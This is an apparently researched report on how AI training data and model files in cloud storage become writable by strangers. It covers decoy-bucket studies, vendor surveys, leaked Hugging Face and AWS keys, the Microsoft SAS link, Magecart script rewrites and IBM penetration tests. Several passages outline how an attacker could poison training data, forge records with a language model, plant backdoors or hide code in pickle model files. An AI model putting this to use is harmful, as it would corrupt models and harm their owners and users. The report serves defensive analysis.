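Around the end of 2022, Censys published *Using Censys to Find Misconfigured S3*, one of the last outside counts of writable buckets. Its researchers found 7,640 potential S3 buckets in under an hour. They classed 49 as readable and writable by anyone, and listed 16 with anonymous write access. Together these make up less than 1 per cent of the buckets found, but the search was quick and the sample small.

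No published scan appears to have counted writable buckets since AWS changed its defaults in April 2023, though newer studies count listable ones. El Yadmani and colleagues took their data from GrayhatWarfare, a search engine for open buckets. Its index held 647,673 buckets in July 2023, 416,693 that September and 453,296 in January 2024, of which 316,180 were on Amazon. The new defaults may not explain the fall, because they didn't close existing buckets and GrayhatWarfare removes entries on request. El Yadmani and colleagues found no pattern in the changes.

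*19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet. No Password Required* (Paganini, 2026) reports the most recent count, by Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software. The company found 535,480 listable buckets on five cloud services in March 2026, and more than two-thirds of the exposed storage was on Amazon. A great deal of storage was therefore still publicly readable three years after the change. Stratosphere's 13 per cent is a poor basis for estimating how many of these buckets are writable, because it came from an unusual group of buckets, years before AWS turned ACLs off by default.

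Write access is also harder to study than read access. A harmless request can show whether a bucket is listable, but a reliable test for write access puts a file in someone else's storage, so Continella and colleagues took several precautions. Reading a bucket's ACL avoids this intrusion, but it no longer works well on Amazon because it misses new buckets that a misconfigured policy has opened.

### What strangers did in 112 decoy buckets

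A scan records a bucket's state at one moment and usually can't identify earlier visitors. To observe visitors directly, Izhikevich, Voelker and colleagues created 112 S3 buckets that anyone could read and write to, as described in *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*. They opened the buckets on 18 February 2022 and kept them open for six months. Versioning preserved every copy of what strangers uploaded. Visitors couldn't delete the team's own files, but the logs recorded any attempts to do so.

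The team chose the bucket names to learn how strangers find open storage. They gave 48 buckets names like "teslaproduction", based on companies, universities and government bodies, and took 12 names from the word lists in popular tools for guessing bucket names. Another 40 had random names, half of which the team leaked in places such as GitHub and Twitter. Each bucket contained the same nine files, including a fake client list, mail archives, a login key and a cryptocurrency wallet.

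Someone listed the contents of a bucket called "walmartdownload" within 40 minutes. Over the six months, 6,567 internet addresses sent requests to the decoys. On average, 195 addresses visited each bucket with a company's name, compared with about six for each random name the team had leaked. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024), a summary by one of the researchers, concludes that visitors found the buckets by guessing names, not through links. The detailed results are slightly less clear-cut, since a few dozen addresses did visit names the team had put on a web page or in a tweet. Still, strangers are likely to find a bucket named after the company that owns it, even if nobody publishes the address.

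In an earlier version of the paper, Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues (2023) group the visits into pairs of visitor address and bucket. In 59 per cent of these pairs, the visitor only checked whether the bucket existed, and in another 29 per cent the visitor only listed its files. More than 700 addresses tried to download something, and just over 100 uploaded a file.

The first upload came after 10 days and was a warning, with instructions for making the bucket private. Strangers uploaded 206 files in total, of which 188 were empty. Most of the empty files were probably a simple way to check whether a bucket accepted writes. The other 18 included two warnings, six harmless files, and six files that the team couldn't open because the uploaders hadn't given permission.

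The remaining four were malicious. One would have given an outsider control of a server that ran it. Two contained code to send a server's list of user accounts to the uploader, and the fourth sent anyone who opened it to a suspicious website. All four targeted computers that might run or open the files, rather than the data already in the bucket.

Izhikevich and colleagues report that the malicious files reached 16 different buckets. Strangers uploaded files only to buckets whose names came from companies or the guessing tools. There were 30 of these, so by this count more than half received a malicious file. The real number may be lower. According to the paper's earlier version, three of the files appeared in five buckets each and the fourth in one, which adds up to 16 only if no bucket received more than one of them. Two of the files have nearly identical names and look like a pair from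 the same uploader, so they may have gone to the same buckets.

The team included a small program in the bait to see whether anyone would replace it with malware. None of the 18 uploaded files with any content had that program's name. Someone tried to delete a bait file once, 134 days into the study. These results suggest that strangers who can write to a bucket mostly test it or add new files, and rarely touch existing ones. But they had little to gain from editing a fake client list, and the permissions may not have let them overwrite the team's files. Intruders do sometimes overwrite files when they can profit from it. In February 2018, a *Los Angeles Times* website served code for mining cryptocurrency because its S3 bucket let anyone replace its files, according to Continella and colleagues.

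None of the decoys was made to look like a training dataset, so the study can't show whether a stranger who found such a dataset would recognise it or choose to change it.

### Visitors who read what they found

The same team ran a second experiment in October 2022 to see what people did with the files they downloaded. They created 120 buckets named after 60 large American companies. Each bucket contained a note with login details for a server that supposedly belonged to a contractor. The note included only part of the password, with instructions for readers to add their own three-digit code.

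Visitors from 182 addresses downloaded the note, and the researchers traced more than 3,000 login attempts to eight visitors. Three tried all 1,000 possible codes, so they had understood the instructions. Such a visitor could probably work out the purpose of a file called "train.jsonl" that contained questions and model answers. But a working password is useful immediately, while a forged training record is useful only if the company trains on it and the attacker can later exploit the model.

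Over the two experiments, AWS alerted the team to only four of the 232 buckets. It sent some of those alerts because people at two of the companies had reported buckets that used their company's name.

### Why nobody wrote to the earlier decoys

Cable and colleagues had got a very different result with their own decoys. In October 2020 they created buckets with the same 35 names on Amazon, Google and Alibaba, and let anyone read from and write to them. The first requests arrived within a day. By January 2021 strangers had sent 563 requests, including 52 that checked the permissions, but nobody had tried to write anything.

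The low traffic may be enough to explain the lack of uploads. In the 2022 study, about 1.5 per cent of visiting addresses uploaded a file, and visitors to the busiest buckets sent roughly three to five requests each. At those rates, 563 requests would come from about 110 to 190 visitors and include two or three uploads. Getting none could easily be chance, especially if a single visitor tends to upload to several buckets at once.

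The buckets' names and hosts help explain why so few people visited. Of the 35 names, 25 were random strings and only five combined an organisation with another word, as in "Stanford-production". In the 2022 study, no bucket named after a university received an upload. Two-thirds of the earlier decoys were on Google and Alibaba, where strangers showed much less interest than on Amazon.

The earlier decoys were empty, which may have deterred some visitors. This probably mattered less than the names, since most of the later uploads were empty files that look like automatic tests. The earlier decoys were also open for less time, but this doesn't explain much either. They were open for more than 71 days, the average time before the first upload among the 2022 buckets that received any.

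The risk of an unwanted write therefore seems to depend heavily on what a bucket is called and where it is. If the retailer keeps its conversations in an S3 bucket whose name includes the company's, the 2022 results are the better guide to what strangers would do there. If the name is a long random string, the bucket could stay open for months without a stranger guessing it, but someone who saw the address in a script could still find it.

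## Surveys of AI storage in company accounts and of leaked credentials

Unlike internet scanners, security vendors can often tell whether a bucket feeds a training job, because customers give the vendors' software access to the settings of a whole cloud account. Tenable has used that access to estimate how many organisations leave training buckets poorly protected. Other researchers have searched public code and datasets for leaked credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, which can give access to a bucket even when its settings look safe.

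### Tenable's figures for Amazon Bedrock

Tenable (2025) announced in March 2025 that 14 per cent of organisations using Amazon Bedrock did not explicitly block public access to at least one training bucket, and that 5 per cent had at least one "overly permissive" bucket, citing its *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025*. According to AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures*, the data came from Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud accounts that Tenable's products scanned between December 2022 and November 2024. Tenable mentions about 44,000 customers worldwide in the announcement but does not state how many of them the two figures cover.

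The announcement is also imprecise about which organisations the percentages cover. In the passages that AWSInsider quotes from the report, the first figure, 14.3 per cent, is a share of organisations that have configured Bedrock *training buckets*. Many Bedrock customers may use only ready-made models and have no such bucket, so the share of all Bedrock customers could be much lower. The 5 per cent figure is a share of all organisations that have configured Bedrock. If only half of those had a training bucket, 10 per cent of the organisations with training buckets would have an overly permissive one.

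Both figures are shares of organisations, not of buckets. An organisation counts if at least one of its training buckets has the fault, however many it owns. If every organisation had five training buckets and the fault occurred at random, 5 per cent of organisations would have an overly permissive bucket when only about 1 per cent of buckets were affected. The share of organisations is still worth knowing because an attacker needs only one faulty bucket, but it makes large companies look worse than equally careful small ones.

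Orca Security's *2024 State of AI Security Report* (2024) dates Bedrock's general release to September 2023, five months after AWS began blocking public access to new buckets. A training bucket without the block is therefore probably either an older one the company reused or a newer one whose block somebody removed. Tenable also does not make clear whether it checked for account-wide blocks, which protect buckets that have no block of their own.

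### Unblocked buckets that strangers can't write to

"Not explicitly blocked" is a much weaker condition than "publicly writable". Suppose the retailer created its training bucket with a script in 2021 and never turned on Block Public Access. If neither the bucket's policy nor its ACL gives outsiders access, S3 would refuse a stranger's upload, but Tenable would still count the retailer among the 14 per cent.

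The missing block matters only if someone makes another mistake, such as attaching the policy that opened "support/clean/" to everyone. Tenable's first figure therefore includes both organisations whose training buckets are already open and those where one such mistake would open them.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, which covers ordinary storage, found in 2024 that 79 per cent of S3 buckets had a public access block, up from 73 per cent a year earlier, and that 1.48 per cent were effectively public. At most about 7 per cent of the buckets without a block were therefore public, and some of those would have been readable but not writable.

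If the same 7 per cent applied to Tenable's organisations, and each had one unblocked training bucket, about 1 per cent of organisations with training buckets would have a public one. The true figure could be lower, because Datadog's figure includes buckets that companies opened on purpose, for instance to serve pictures on a website, and companies seldom have a good reason to make training data public. However, people who set up AI projects in a hurry may be less careful than average, which would raise the figure.

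Tenable's 5 per cent is closer to a measure of open storage. The report warns that attackers could use overly permissive buckets to modify data, steal confidential information or disrupt training. But the announcement doesn't define "overly permissive", which could cover a bucket that anyone can read but not change, or one that too many of the company's staff can change. If Tenable's checks caught every publicly writable bucket, 5 per cent is an upper limit on the share of its Bedrock-using customers that had one, and the real share is probably much lower.

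The figures cover only Bedrock. Tenable found that a quarter of AWS users had configured SageMaker, whereas Orca Security found that 11 per cent of organisations on AWS had Bedrock in 2024. Tenable's key findings on SageMaker are about the notebooks in which engineers run code, so they don't show how many SageMaker customers have an open training bucket.

### What the other surveys measure

Vendors have published newer and larger surveys of AI in the cloud, but their headline figures concern other topics. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of hundreds of thousands of cloud environments throughout 2025. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) summarises a follow-up to the 2025 report, with AI data up to December 2025, according to Voice&Data. Orca Security also published a new edition in 2026, which the Cloud Security Alliance,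 an industry body, presents on its blog.

| Survey | Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Orca Security, 2024 | 45% of SageMaker buckets have the old default name | Whether a stranger can guess the bucket's name |
| Orca Security, 2024 | 35% of organisations using Hugging Face have an exposed access key | Keys left in code |
| SiliconANGLE on Wiz, 2026 | 81% of environments run managed AI services | How many companies use AI |
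| Tenable, 2026 | 18% of organisations have overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services can use | Excess permissions inside an account |
| Cloud Security Alliance on Orca, 2026 | 81% of organisations that deploy AI packages have at least one with a known vulnerability | Flaws in software |

Orca Security cites Aqua Security's discovery that an attacker could register a SageMaker bucket's predictable name before the customer did. But the buckets in the 45 per cent already belong to customers, so nobody else can take their names. A predictable name makes a bucket easier to find, but an attacker still needs permission to write to it. Orca Security advises customers to rename these buckets, which in practice means copying the data to a new bucket. If a customer then deletes the old bucket, someone else can register its name.

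The 35 per cent figure is more relevant to write access, since some Hugging Face keys let their holder change datasets. Orca Security found these keys in code repositories, but only some of those repositories are public, and Orca doesn't give the share of keys with write access. It found 77 per cent of the exposed Hugging Face keys in a repository's commit history, its record of past versions. An engineer who deletes a key from the current version of a file can easily forget that it remains in the history.

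Tenable's 18 per cent figure concerns a risk that begins once an intruder is inside a company's systems. A training job uses a role to read its data, and if that role can also write, someone who takes over the job can change the dataset even if the bucket is closed to the public. Software flaws could create the same risk by letting an intruder onto a machine that has legitimate access to the data.

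### Whose accounts the vendors see

All these surveys draw on the vendors' own customers or on accounts that their products scan, which could bias the results in either direction. Companies that pay for security software may be more careful than others, and the software warns them about open buckets, so the rate elsewhere could be higher. But these companies may also have larger and messier cloud accounts than average, which would raise any figure for the share of companies with at least one open bucket.

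The vendors also have a commercial interest in their findings. Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* acknowledges that the research informs the development of the company's cloud security product, and Orca Security's report ends with a pitch for its own AI posture management. This is unlikely to make the numbers false, but it probably has more influence on which findings a company puts in its announcement and how it words them. For example, "do not explicitly block public access" sounds much worse than "rely on their other permissions being right", though for most buckets the two mean the same thing.

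The 5 per cent figure is somewhat easier to trust because it is less useful for sales, and the report calls it a "small but important portion". Not all vendors stress poisoning. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), updated in November, argues that AI has mainly amplified familiar cloud risks, such as misconfigurations and weak identity controls, and warns against seeing current attacks as mostly new techniques like model poisoning.

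### A search through 7.6 petabytes of public datasets

Surveys of bucket settings don't measure access by strangers who have a working key. The best source on leaked keys is a scan by Truffle Security, which makes the credential scanner TruffleHog. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, describes how the company copied every public dataset on Hugging Face, including all branches and large files. It converted archives and compressed data formats into plain text and ran TruffleHog on the resulting files, about 187 million in all. The tool found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

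The post is dated 1 June 2026 but was probably finished in late July or early August. It mentions the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The index of Truffle Security's blog, *The Dig*, also lists the post between the release notes for July and August.

TruffleHog looks for text in the format of a known type of credential, then contacts the service that issued the credential to verify that it still works. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* warns that this check can fail for technical reasons, such as a network error, so some credentials that the tool couldn't verify may also work. The scan also did not finish cleanly for about 145,000 of the roughly 815,000 dataset repositories. The figure of 221,303 is therefore more likely to undercount than overcount the credentials that worked at the time.

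Most of these credentials don't allow anyone to change training data. They include 8,594 database logins, 5,654 keys for the email service Mailgun and 11,496 keys for AI providers such as OpenAI. A key found in a dataset also doesn't normally give access to that dataset. Someone accidentally publishes the key in code or on a web page, and a program that collects public text copies it into a dataset whose publisher doesn't know the key's owner. There is therefore no reason to think that strangers could write to most of the 6,003 datasets in which keys were found.

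### Tokens that can change datasets on Hugging Face

The credentials most relevant to poisoning were 787 working Hugging Face tokens. Of these, 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. Ayrey doesn't say whether the 70 are included in the 237.

Truffle Security traced the origin of most of the tokens. About 700 had reached the datasets through other people's collections of public text, while owners had leaked 63 into their own space on Hugging Face. The second group is worrying because anyone who finds such a token has also found a dataset they may be able to change with it. A product chief at an AI infrastructure company left a write token inside the company's own benchmark dataset, and an administrator of several organisations that publish training data made a similar mistake. The team also found upload tokens in datasets from a data-labelling vendor, the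 kind of firm that the retailer hired.

Ayrey's team did not modify anything with the credentials, so its count of write tokens must be based on the permissions that Hugging Face reported. The team doesn't say in the post how many datasets the 237 tokens could change, or whether anyone trains on those datasets. Some of the tokens may belong to students with one abandoned project.

Hugging Face runs TruffleHog on each upload and emails the upload's owner if it finds a working credential. For organisations on its Enterprise plan, it also automatically cancels Hugging Face tokens that appear in public. These measures failed for the tokens in the scan because the tokens came from accounts without that plan or were in text that someone else had collected. In the second case, the email goes to someone who can't cancel the token because it isn't theirs.

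Only cancelling a leaked key makes it harmless, because people copy public datasets into new ones, and deleting the original file leaves those copies in place. About 44 per cent of the working credentials appeared in more than one dataset. One key, which somebody had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation, appeared in 1,131.

### Keys to buckets that block public access

Suppose the retailer deletes its careless policy, turns off ACLs and enables all four Block Public Access settings, but an engineer has left an AWS access key in a notebook on a public website. If the key allows uploads to the bucket, the training file is still exposed, because Block Public Access doesn't stop a stranger who uses the key. A survey like Tenable's would count the bucket as safe because it passes every test for public access.

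Truffle Security found keys that reached buckets of this kind. Of the AWS keys in the datasets, 3,343 passed an identity check and 907 could list the S3 buckets in their account. The listings showed 8,676 buckets. For the largest accounts, the team read the bucket settings and measured 51.7 terabytes in buckets that block public access. It did not list, download or change any files.

These numbers therefore show that strangers could see past the block, but not that they could write to the buckets, because a key that can list an account's buckets may not have permission to upload to them. Ayrey mentions bucket names with words such as "backup", "invoice", "customer" and "billing", which suggest ordinary business records rather than training data.

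Truffle Security's later study, *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (19 August 2026), counts 8,482 working AWS keys in 3,394 public Hugging Face datasets. The count is more than twice that in Ayrey's post, probably in part because it includes keys that the company's scanners had found since August 2022. Root keys, which control a whole AWS account, made up 17.9 per cent of the 8,482. Someone with a root key can normally write to every bucket in the account and turn off its protections.

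The same study tested 10,616 leaked AWS keys from all sources on 10 August and found that 88 per cent still worked. The median age was five years among the working keys whose age the team could see. The study identified 768 keys that gave full control of a company's account.

But a working key can be of almost no use to an attacker. Among the accounts whose bills the team could read, median spending in July 2026 was three cents, which suggests that most held abandoned experiments. AWS had also noticed some of the leaks, and 12 per cent of the active users whose permissions the team tried to examine had an AWS policy attached that restricts what the key can do. These keys still pass an identity check, so they count as working even if they can no longer do much harm. Truffle Security published the study alongside a new product that shows what a leaked AWS key can reach, so it too had an interest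 in showing the danger.

### The search for Hugging Face tokens in 2023

An earlier study did test whether someone could use a leaked token to change something. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how the security company Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face in November 2023 for text in the format of a Hugging Face token. GitHub showed only the first 100 results of each search, so Lanyado ran many narrower searches, each for tokens that began with different letters. A "whoami" request then showed whether a token worked, who owned it and what it could do.

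The search found 1,681 working tokens, 655 of which had write permission. With those, Lasso Security could write to 14 datasets that people downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month. The dataset count is more useful than the token count because it covers data that others were using. The company also created an empty model repository called "test" in the account where Meta publishes its Llama models. This went further than Ayrey's team was willing to go, and it proved that at least one token could add files to a major developer's account.

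Lanyado found 655 tokens with write access in 2023 by searching code on two websites, while Truffle Security found 237 in 2026 by searching only the public datasets on one of them. Because the searches differed in scope, the drop doesn't show that people have become more careful. The share of working tokens with write access was similar, 39 per cent in the first study and 30 per cent in the second.

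Meta, Google, Microsoft and many others cancelled their tokens the same day Lanyado warned them. Writing to each owner isn't practical for 221,303 credentials, so Truffle Security asked the issuing services to cancel them in bulk. It has since set up a revocation programme with several of those services, including Hugging Face.

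## Reported incidents and security tests

The best-documented exposure of AI storage began in 2020, when Microsoft researchers put a signed Azure link in public code so that anyone could download their image-recognition models. The link gave full control of a whole storage account, but no misuse of it is publicly known. Criminals have rewritten website scripts in other companies' open storage buckets, and IBM's security testers have used stolen credentials to get into training platforms and change files. As of December 2026, no public report describes a model that outsiders poisoned through exposed storage.

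### The link in Microsoft's repository

The GitHub repository, "robust-models-transfer", belonged to Microsoft's AI research division and offered code and models for image recognition, with instructions to download a model file from an Azure address and load it with a script. Wiz found the address while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. The address was a SAS link that covered the whole storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 Microsoft employees.

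Anyone with the link could also overwrite or delete any file in the account. Wiz doesn't describe trying to write any files, and didn't need to, because a SAS link lists its own permissions. The account would still have looked private to an administrator, because the write permission was in the link and not in the account's settings.

The researchers first published the link on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, somebody extended the expiry date to 6 October 2051, presumably because downloads had stopped working. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. Wiz's timeline lists no other change to the link, so strangers could probably have altered files in the account for about 35 months.

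### What a stranger could have done with the models

According to Wiz, the model files used pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file can include code that Python runs when it loads the file. An attacker could have downloaded one of Microsoft's models, added such code and uploaded the result under the old name. Anyone who then followed the repository's directions would have run the attacker's code on their own machine. The model could still have worked, so the user might have noticed nothing. People who had downloaded the models before the change would have been safe, so Wiz slightly overstates the risk when it writes that every user who trusted the repository would have been infected.

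An attacker could instead have altered a model's weights to plant a backdoor. This takes some knowledge of machine learning, but the damage could have spread further, because Microsoft offered the models for use in other people's training code and models built on them might have inherited the backdoor.

The link served models, according to the body of Wiz's report, though Wiz's own summary calls the files training data, as press reports often did (e.g. Fortune, 2023). Someone who replaced a model would have attacked its users directly, with no training run in between. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft mentions any training data among the other 38 terabytes. The case is therefore good evidence of how AI storage comes to be writable, but it doesn't show that anyone could have poisoned a Microsoft model by changing its training data.

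### A correct warning that Microsoft dismissed

Microsoft (2023) explains that it regularly scans the full history of its public repositories for exposed credentials. The scan had flagged the exact link that Wiz later reported, but Microsoft's process wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. The company says it has fixed the cause, but doesn't say when the mistake happened or whether a person or a program made it. A reviewer who didn't read the permissions in the link could easily have taken it for a public download of public models, which is what it was intended to be.

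GitHub runs a separate check for exposed SAS links, using rules that Microsoft supplies. At the time, the check looked for links to sensitive content, such as disk images and private keys. Microsoft has since extended it to any link with excessive permissions or an expiry date too far in the future.

A Wiz researcher told TechTarget that practically anyone could have found and exploited the link. Microsoft investigated and concluded that the exposure put no customers at risk, but it didn't say whether anyone other than Wiz had used the link to write to the storage account. Microsoft may not have been able to tell, because, according to Wiz, Azure records the use of individual SAS links only if the owner has turned on logging for that account. Otherwise Azure keeps summary figures for up to 93 days, which would have covered about three of the 35 months.

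In April 2025 the security company Trend Micro described other Microsoft SAS links with similar faults, which could have let an attacker replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft utility for Windows. Trend Micro presents this as a possible attack and says its researchers made no unauthorised changes to other people's data.

### Criminals who rewrote scripts in open buckets

The largest known campaign against writable buckets began in April 2019 and aimed to steal card details from online shoppers. The security company RiskIQ attributed it to Magecart, a name for several criminal groups that specialise in such thefts. According to Help Net Security's *Magecart compromised 17,000+ sites through unsecured Amazon S3 buckets*, the attackers automatically scanned S3 for buckets that anyone could read and change. They downloaded any JavaScript files they found, which run in visitors' browsers,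 added card-stealing code at the bottom and uploaded the altered files over the originals.

The altered scripts reached more than 17,000 web domains, including some of the 2,000 most visited sites. This figure counts domains, and one bucket can serve many of them. A card skimmer works only on payment pages, but the attackers made no effort to target them. RiskIQ's announcement, carried by Finextra, calls the approach "spray and pray". Many of the altered scripts probably never ran on a payment page, but each extra bucket took the attackers almost no effort.

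Visitors to the decoy buckets of 2022 had rarely touched existing files, but those decoys held nothing that a website would run.

Twilio's *Incident Report* (2020) describes one attack in more detail. Twilio, which sells communications software, kept a JavaScript library in an S3 bucket for customers to use in their applications. At 1.12 pm Pacific time on 19 July 2020, someone using the anonymising network Tor replaced the library with an altered copy. The added code made users' browsers load an outside address, and Twilio believes the aim was to show malicious advertising on mobile phones. Twilio received an alert about eight hours after the change and restored the file roughly an hour later. Saved copies of the altered library may have stayed in circulation for up to another day.

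The bucket's policy had let anyone read and write that path for more than four years. The path was private when Twilio created it in 2015. Five months later, engineers loosened the permissions while troubleshooting a build system and didn't properly reset them after fixing the problem.

After the attack, Twilio checked its other buckets and found more that outsiders could write to. One was a backup of the attacked bucket and had a copy of its access policy. Twilio found no tampering in its other buckets and judged the attack opportunistic. The malicious code set a cookie with the misspelt name "jqueryapi1oad", which RiskIQ had already linked to a wider advertising campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *More S3 Buckets Compromised with Magecart and Malicious Redirector* reports that RiskIQ had identified 277 affected sites.

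### Why altered data is harder to exploit than altered code

These attacks show that criminals search for writable buckets on a large scale and overwrite files in them, and that a company can leave a path publicly writable for years without noticing. This part of the attack doesn't depend on what the files are for. A scanner that looks for .js files could look for .jsonl files just as easily, though the later steps of an attack on training data differ a great deal from those of an attack on scripts.

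| | Altered website script | Altered training file |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | Very little, since the same added code works on many sites | The format of the records and roughly what the model is for |
| When the change takes effect | The next time someone loads the page | After a job trains on the file, the model learns the change and the owner deploys it |
| Who might notice | Website visitors, customers and outside researchers | Usually only the owner |
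| What happens when the owner restores the file | The harm stops once saved copies expire | Models already trained on the altered file keep what they learned |

If the card skimmers had found the retailer's "train.jsonl" and added their usual code at the bottom, the new lines wouldn't have been valid records, and the training job would probably have stopped with an error that led an engineer to the file. A crude automated attack on training data is therefore more likely to break a job than to plant a backdoor. To plant one, the attacker would have to write records that look like the retailer's, which a language model can now do with little human work by imitating a sample of customer conversations.

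The attacker would still have to profit from the result. A retailer's poisoned customer-service model might recommend a fraudulent website when a customer uses a certain phrase, but the attacker may never learn whether the retailer has deployed the model.

Model files in the pickle format are a much easier target than training data, because code in them runs as soon as someone loads the file. A criminal who can write to a company's AI storage therefore has good reason to attack the finished models instead, as IBM's testers mostly did.

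### IBM's tests of training platforms

X-Force Red is an IBM team that companies hire to attack their systems as a real intruder would. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes attacks on training platforms that the team has carried out for clients. The attacks all start from valid credentials and involve Amazon's SageMaker, Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and MLflow, an open-source tool that keeps track of models and training runs.

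| Platform | Starting access | What the testers took or changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | A password in a data scientist's notebook, reached through phishing | Copied a model | Theft |
| SageMaker | A code-repository token from an internal file share | Changed the training code | Control of the training machine |
| SageMaker | AWS keys with full access to SageMaker, from a public GitHub account | Changed a notebook's start-up script | Control of the notebook's machine |
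| SageMaker | AWS keys with read access to SageMaker and S3, from a public GitLab account | Copied a model | Theft |
| SageMaker | AWS keys with full access to S3 and read access to SageMaker | Replaced a stored model file | Control of the server that ran the model |
| Azure Machine Learning | A data scientist's access token, obtained through phishing | Replaced a stored model file | Control of the server that ran the model |

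The SageMaker model replacement most closely resembles an attack through an open bucket. The testers didn't need write access to SageMaker. They used their read access to learn which stored file belonged to which model, then overwrote that file in S3. When the client deployed the model, SageMaker loaded the new file and ran the code inside it. A stranger who found a writable bucket full of models might not need SageMaker read access either, if they could guess from the file names which model each file belonged to.

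Hawkins calls this "model poisoning", but the term has a narrower meaning here than in most machine learning research. The testers put code in a model file to control the server, not to change the model's answers. In the basic version of the attack, the malicious file completely replaces the model, so no model remains to produce answers.

The test that changed the training code is more relevant to whether a training job would pick up a stranger's change. Hawkins notes that companies commonly have automation that fetches the latest code and runs it. The altered code therefore reached the training machine as part of the normal routine. An altered dataset could reach a scheduled job in the same way, but none of these attacks changed training data.

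An earlier IBM study, Hawkins and Thompson's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, did cover data poisoning. It examined Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML, a smaller commercial platform. Hawkins and Thompson again started from phished or leaked credentials. Their article describes how they copied private datasets from BigML and models from the other two platforms, and refers readers to a separate whitepaper for the data poisoning demonstration. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning systems, lists training-data poisoning among the attacks that the IBM study showed were possible with valid credentials.

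An intruder with the right credentials can be expected to change a dataset successfully, since the owner's staff do it every day. Evidence of how such changes affect a model would be more informative, but the two IBM articles don't report any test in which a model retrained on altered data misbehaved.

Testers have practical reasons to stop earlier. Taking control of a server already shows the client a serious weakness, whereas a poisoning test would need a full training run and a way to measure the model's behaviour. Hawkins also advises testers to replace models only outside production systems, to limit disruption to the business. In slides for a 2025 conference talk on the same work, Hawkins gives "offensive cybersecurity specialist" as a job description and adds "not a data scientist".

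IBM's tests show that leaked keys like those Truffle Security counted can be enough to attack a training platform. IBM has also published the tool that automates many of the attacks. It doesn't say how many clients it tested or how often the attacks succeeded, so we can't tell from its work how common these weaknesses are.

Criminals have already put malicious code in model files. Hawkins and Thompson mention an attack in which more than 100 models on Hugging Face contained code that gives an outsider control of any computer that loads them.

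### Exposures reported in 2026

Several AI companies exposed their users' data in 2026, but the reports describe outsiders who could read the data and don't mention any changes to it.

The largest incident by volume involved 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found 17.6 million 302.ai files in a publicly accessible Azure container. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), most of the volume was images, video and audio. The container also held more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth. The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company, and the researchers found no evidence that criminals had accessed them.

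Tech Times UK doesn't say whether outsiders could also write to the container. That depends on how it became accessible, which Cybernews couldn't establish. Azure's anonymous access is read-only, so strangers could have changed the files only if the container was open in another way, such as through a SAS link or a leaked account key. The container was described as publicly accessible, which makes anonymous access more likely, so the 302.ai case was probably only a loss of privacy.

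A stranger with write access could have poisoned a model only if someone later trained on the files. 302.ai passes its customers' requests to other companies' models, and Tech Times UK doesn't mention any training on the logs. But each log contains a user's prompt and the model's response, much like the records in the retailer's fine-tuning file. A company that stores such logs for billing or support may later decide to fine-tune a model on them, and by then its staff may not remember that the storage was once open.

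In February an independent researcher reported a similar exposure at Chat & Ask AI, an app that also relies on other companies' models. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that more than 25 million users were affected. The app kept its data on Google's Firebase platform. 404 Media explains that Firebase's defaults make it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and such users could reach the app's storage, much as with Amazon's "Authenticated Users" group. The researcher extracted a sample of about a million messages to analyse.

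The case of MiniMax, a Chinese company that trains its own models, may be more serious. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company's cloud infrastructure exposed confidential user data, including data from some users who had opted out of having it stored. HD Moore of the security company Dragos said that unidentified parties had accessed the data. An intruder who could write to the right storage might be able to influence a model, but the report describes only access to the data.

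Stolen keys also played a part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, as Ayrey notes.

### Why the lack of reported cases is weak evidence

None of these incidents includes every step from open storage to a harmful model, but poisoning could have happened without anyone reporting it. A company must notice that its data has changed before it can report poisoning, and many don't keep the records that would reveal the change. Most of the S3 buckets whose settings strangers could read in 2018 had access logging turned off. Hawkins and Thompson also found few public rules for detecting attacks on training platforms. If a poisoned model malfunctions, its owner may blame poor data or a bad training run and retrain the model without looking for an intruder.

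A company that finds tampering may not disclose it. Data breach laws mainly require companies to report the loss of personal information, and an attacker can add forged records to a dataset without taking any personal information. Twilio had to warn customers because the altered file was in their applications, but a company whose internal model was poisoned by a stranger's records can often replace the model without telling anyone.

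Outside researchers don't fill this gap, because they can seldom test the effects of a write. Microsoft says in Trend Micro's article that using a token to access other people's data breaks the rules of its Azure reward programme, and it asks researchers to report suspicious links without testing them. Schneier on Security's *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* (2025) calls watchTowr's takeover of abandoned buckets a supply-chain attack waiting to happen, but watchTowr likewise didn't send altered software to anyone. Such limits protect the owners, but they also mean that published research contains many cases where tampering was possible and very few where it happened.

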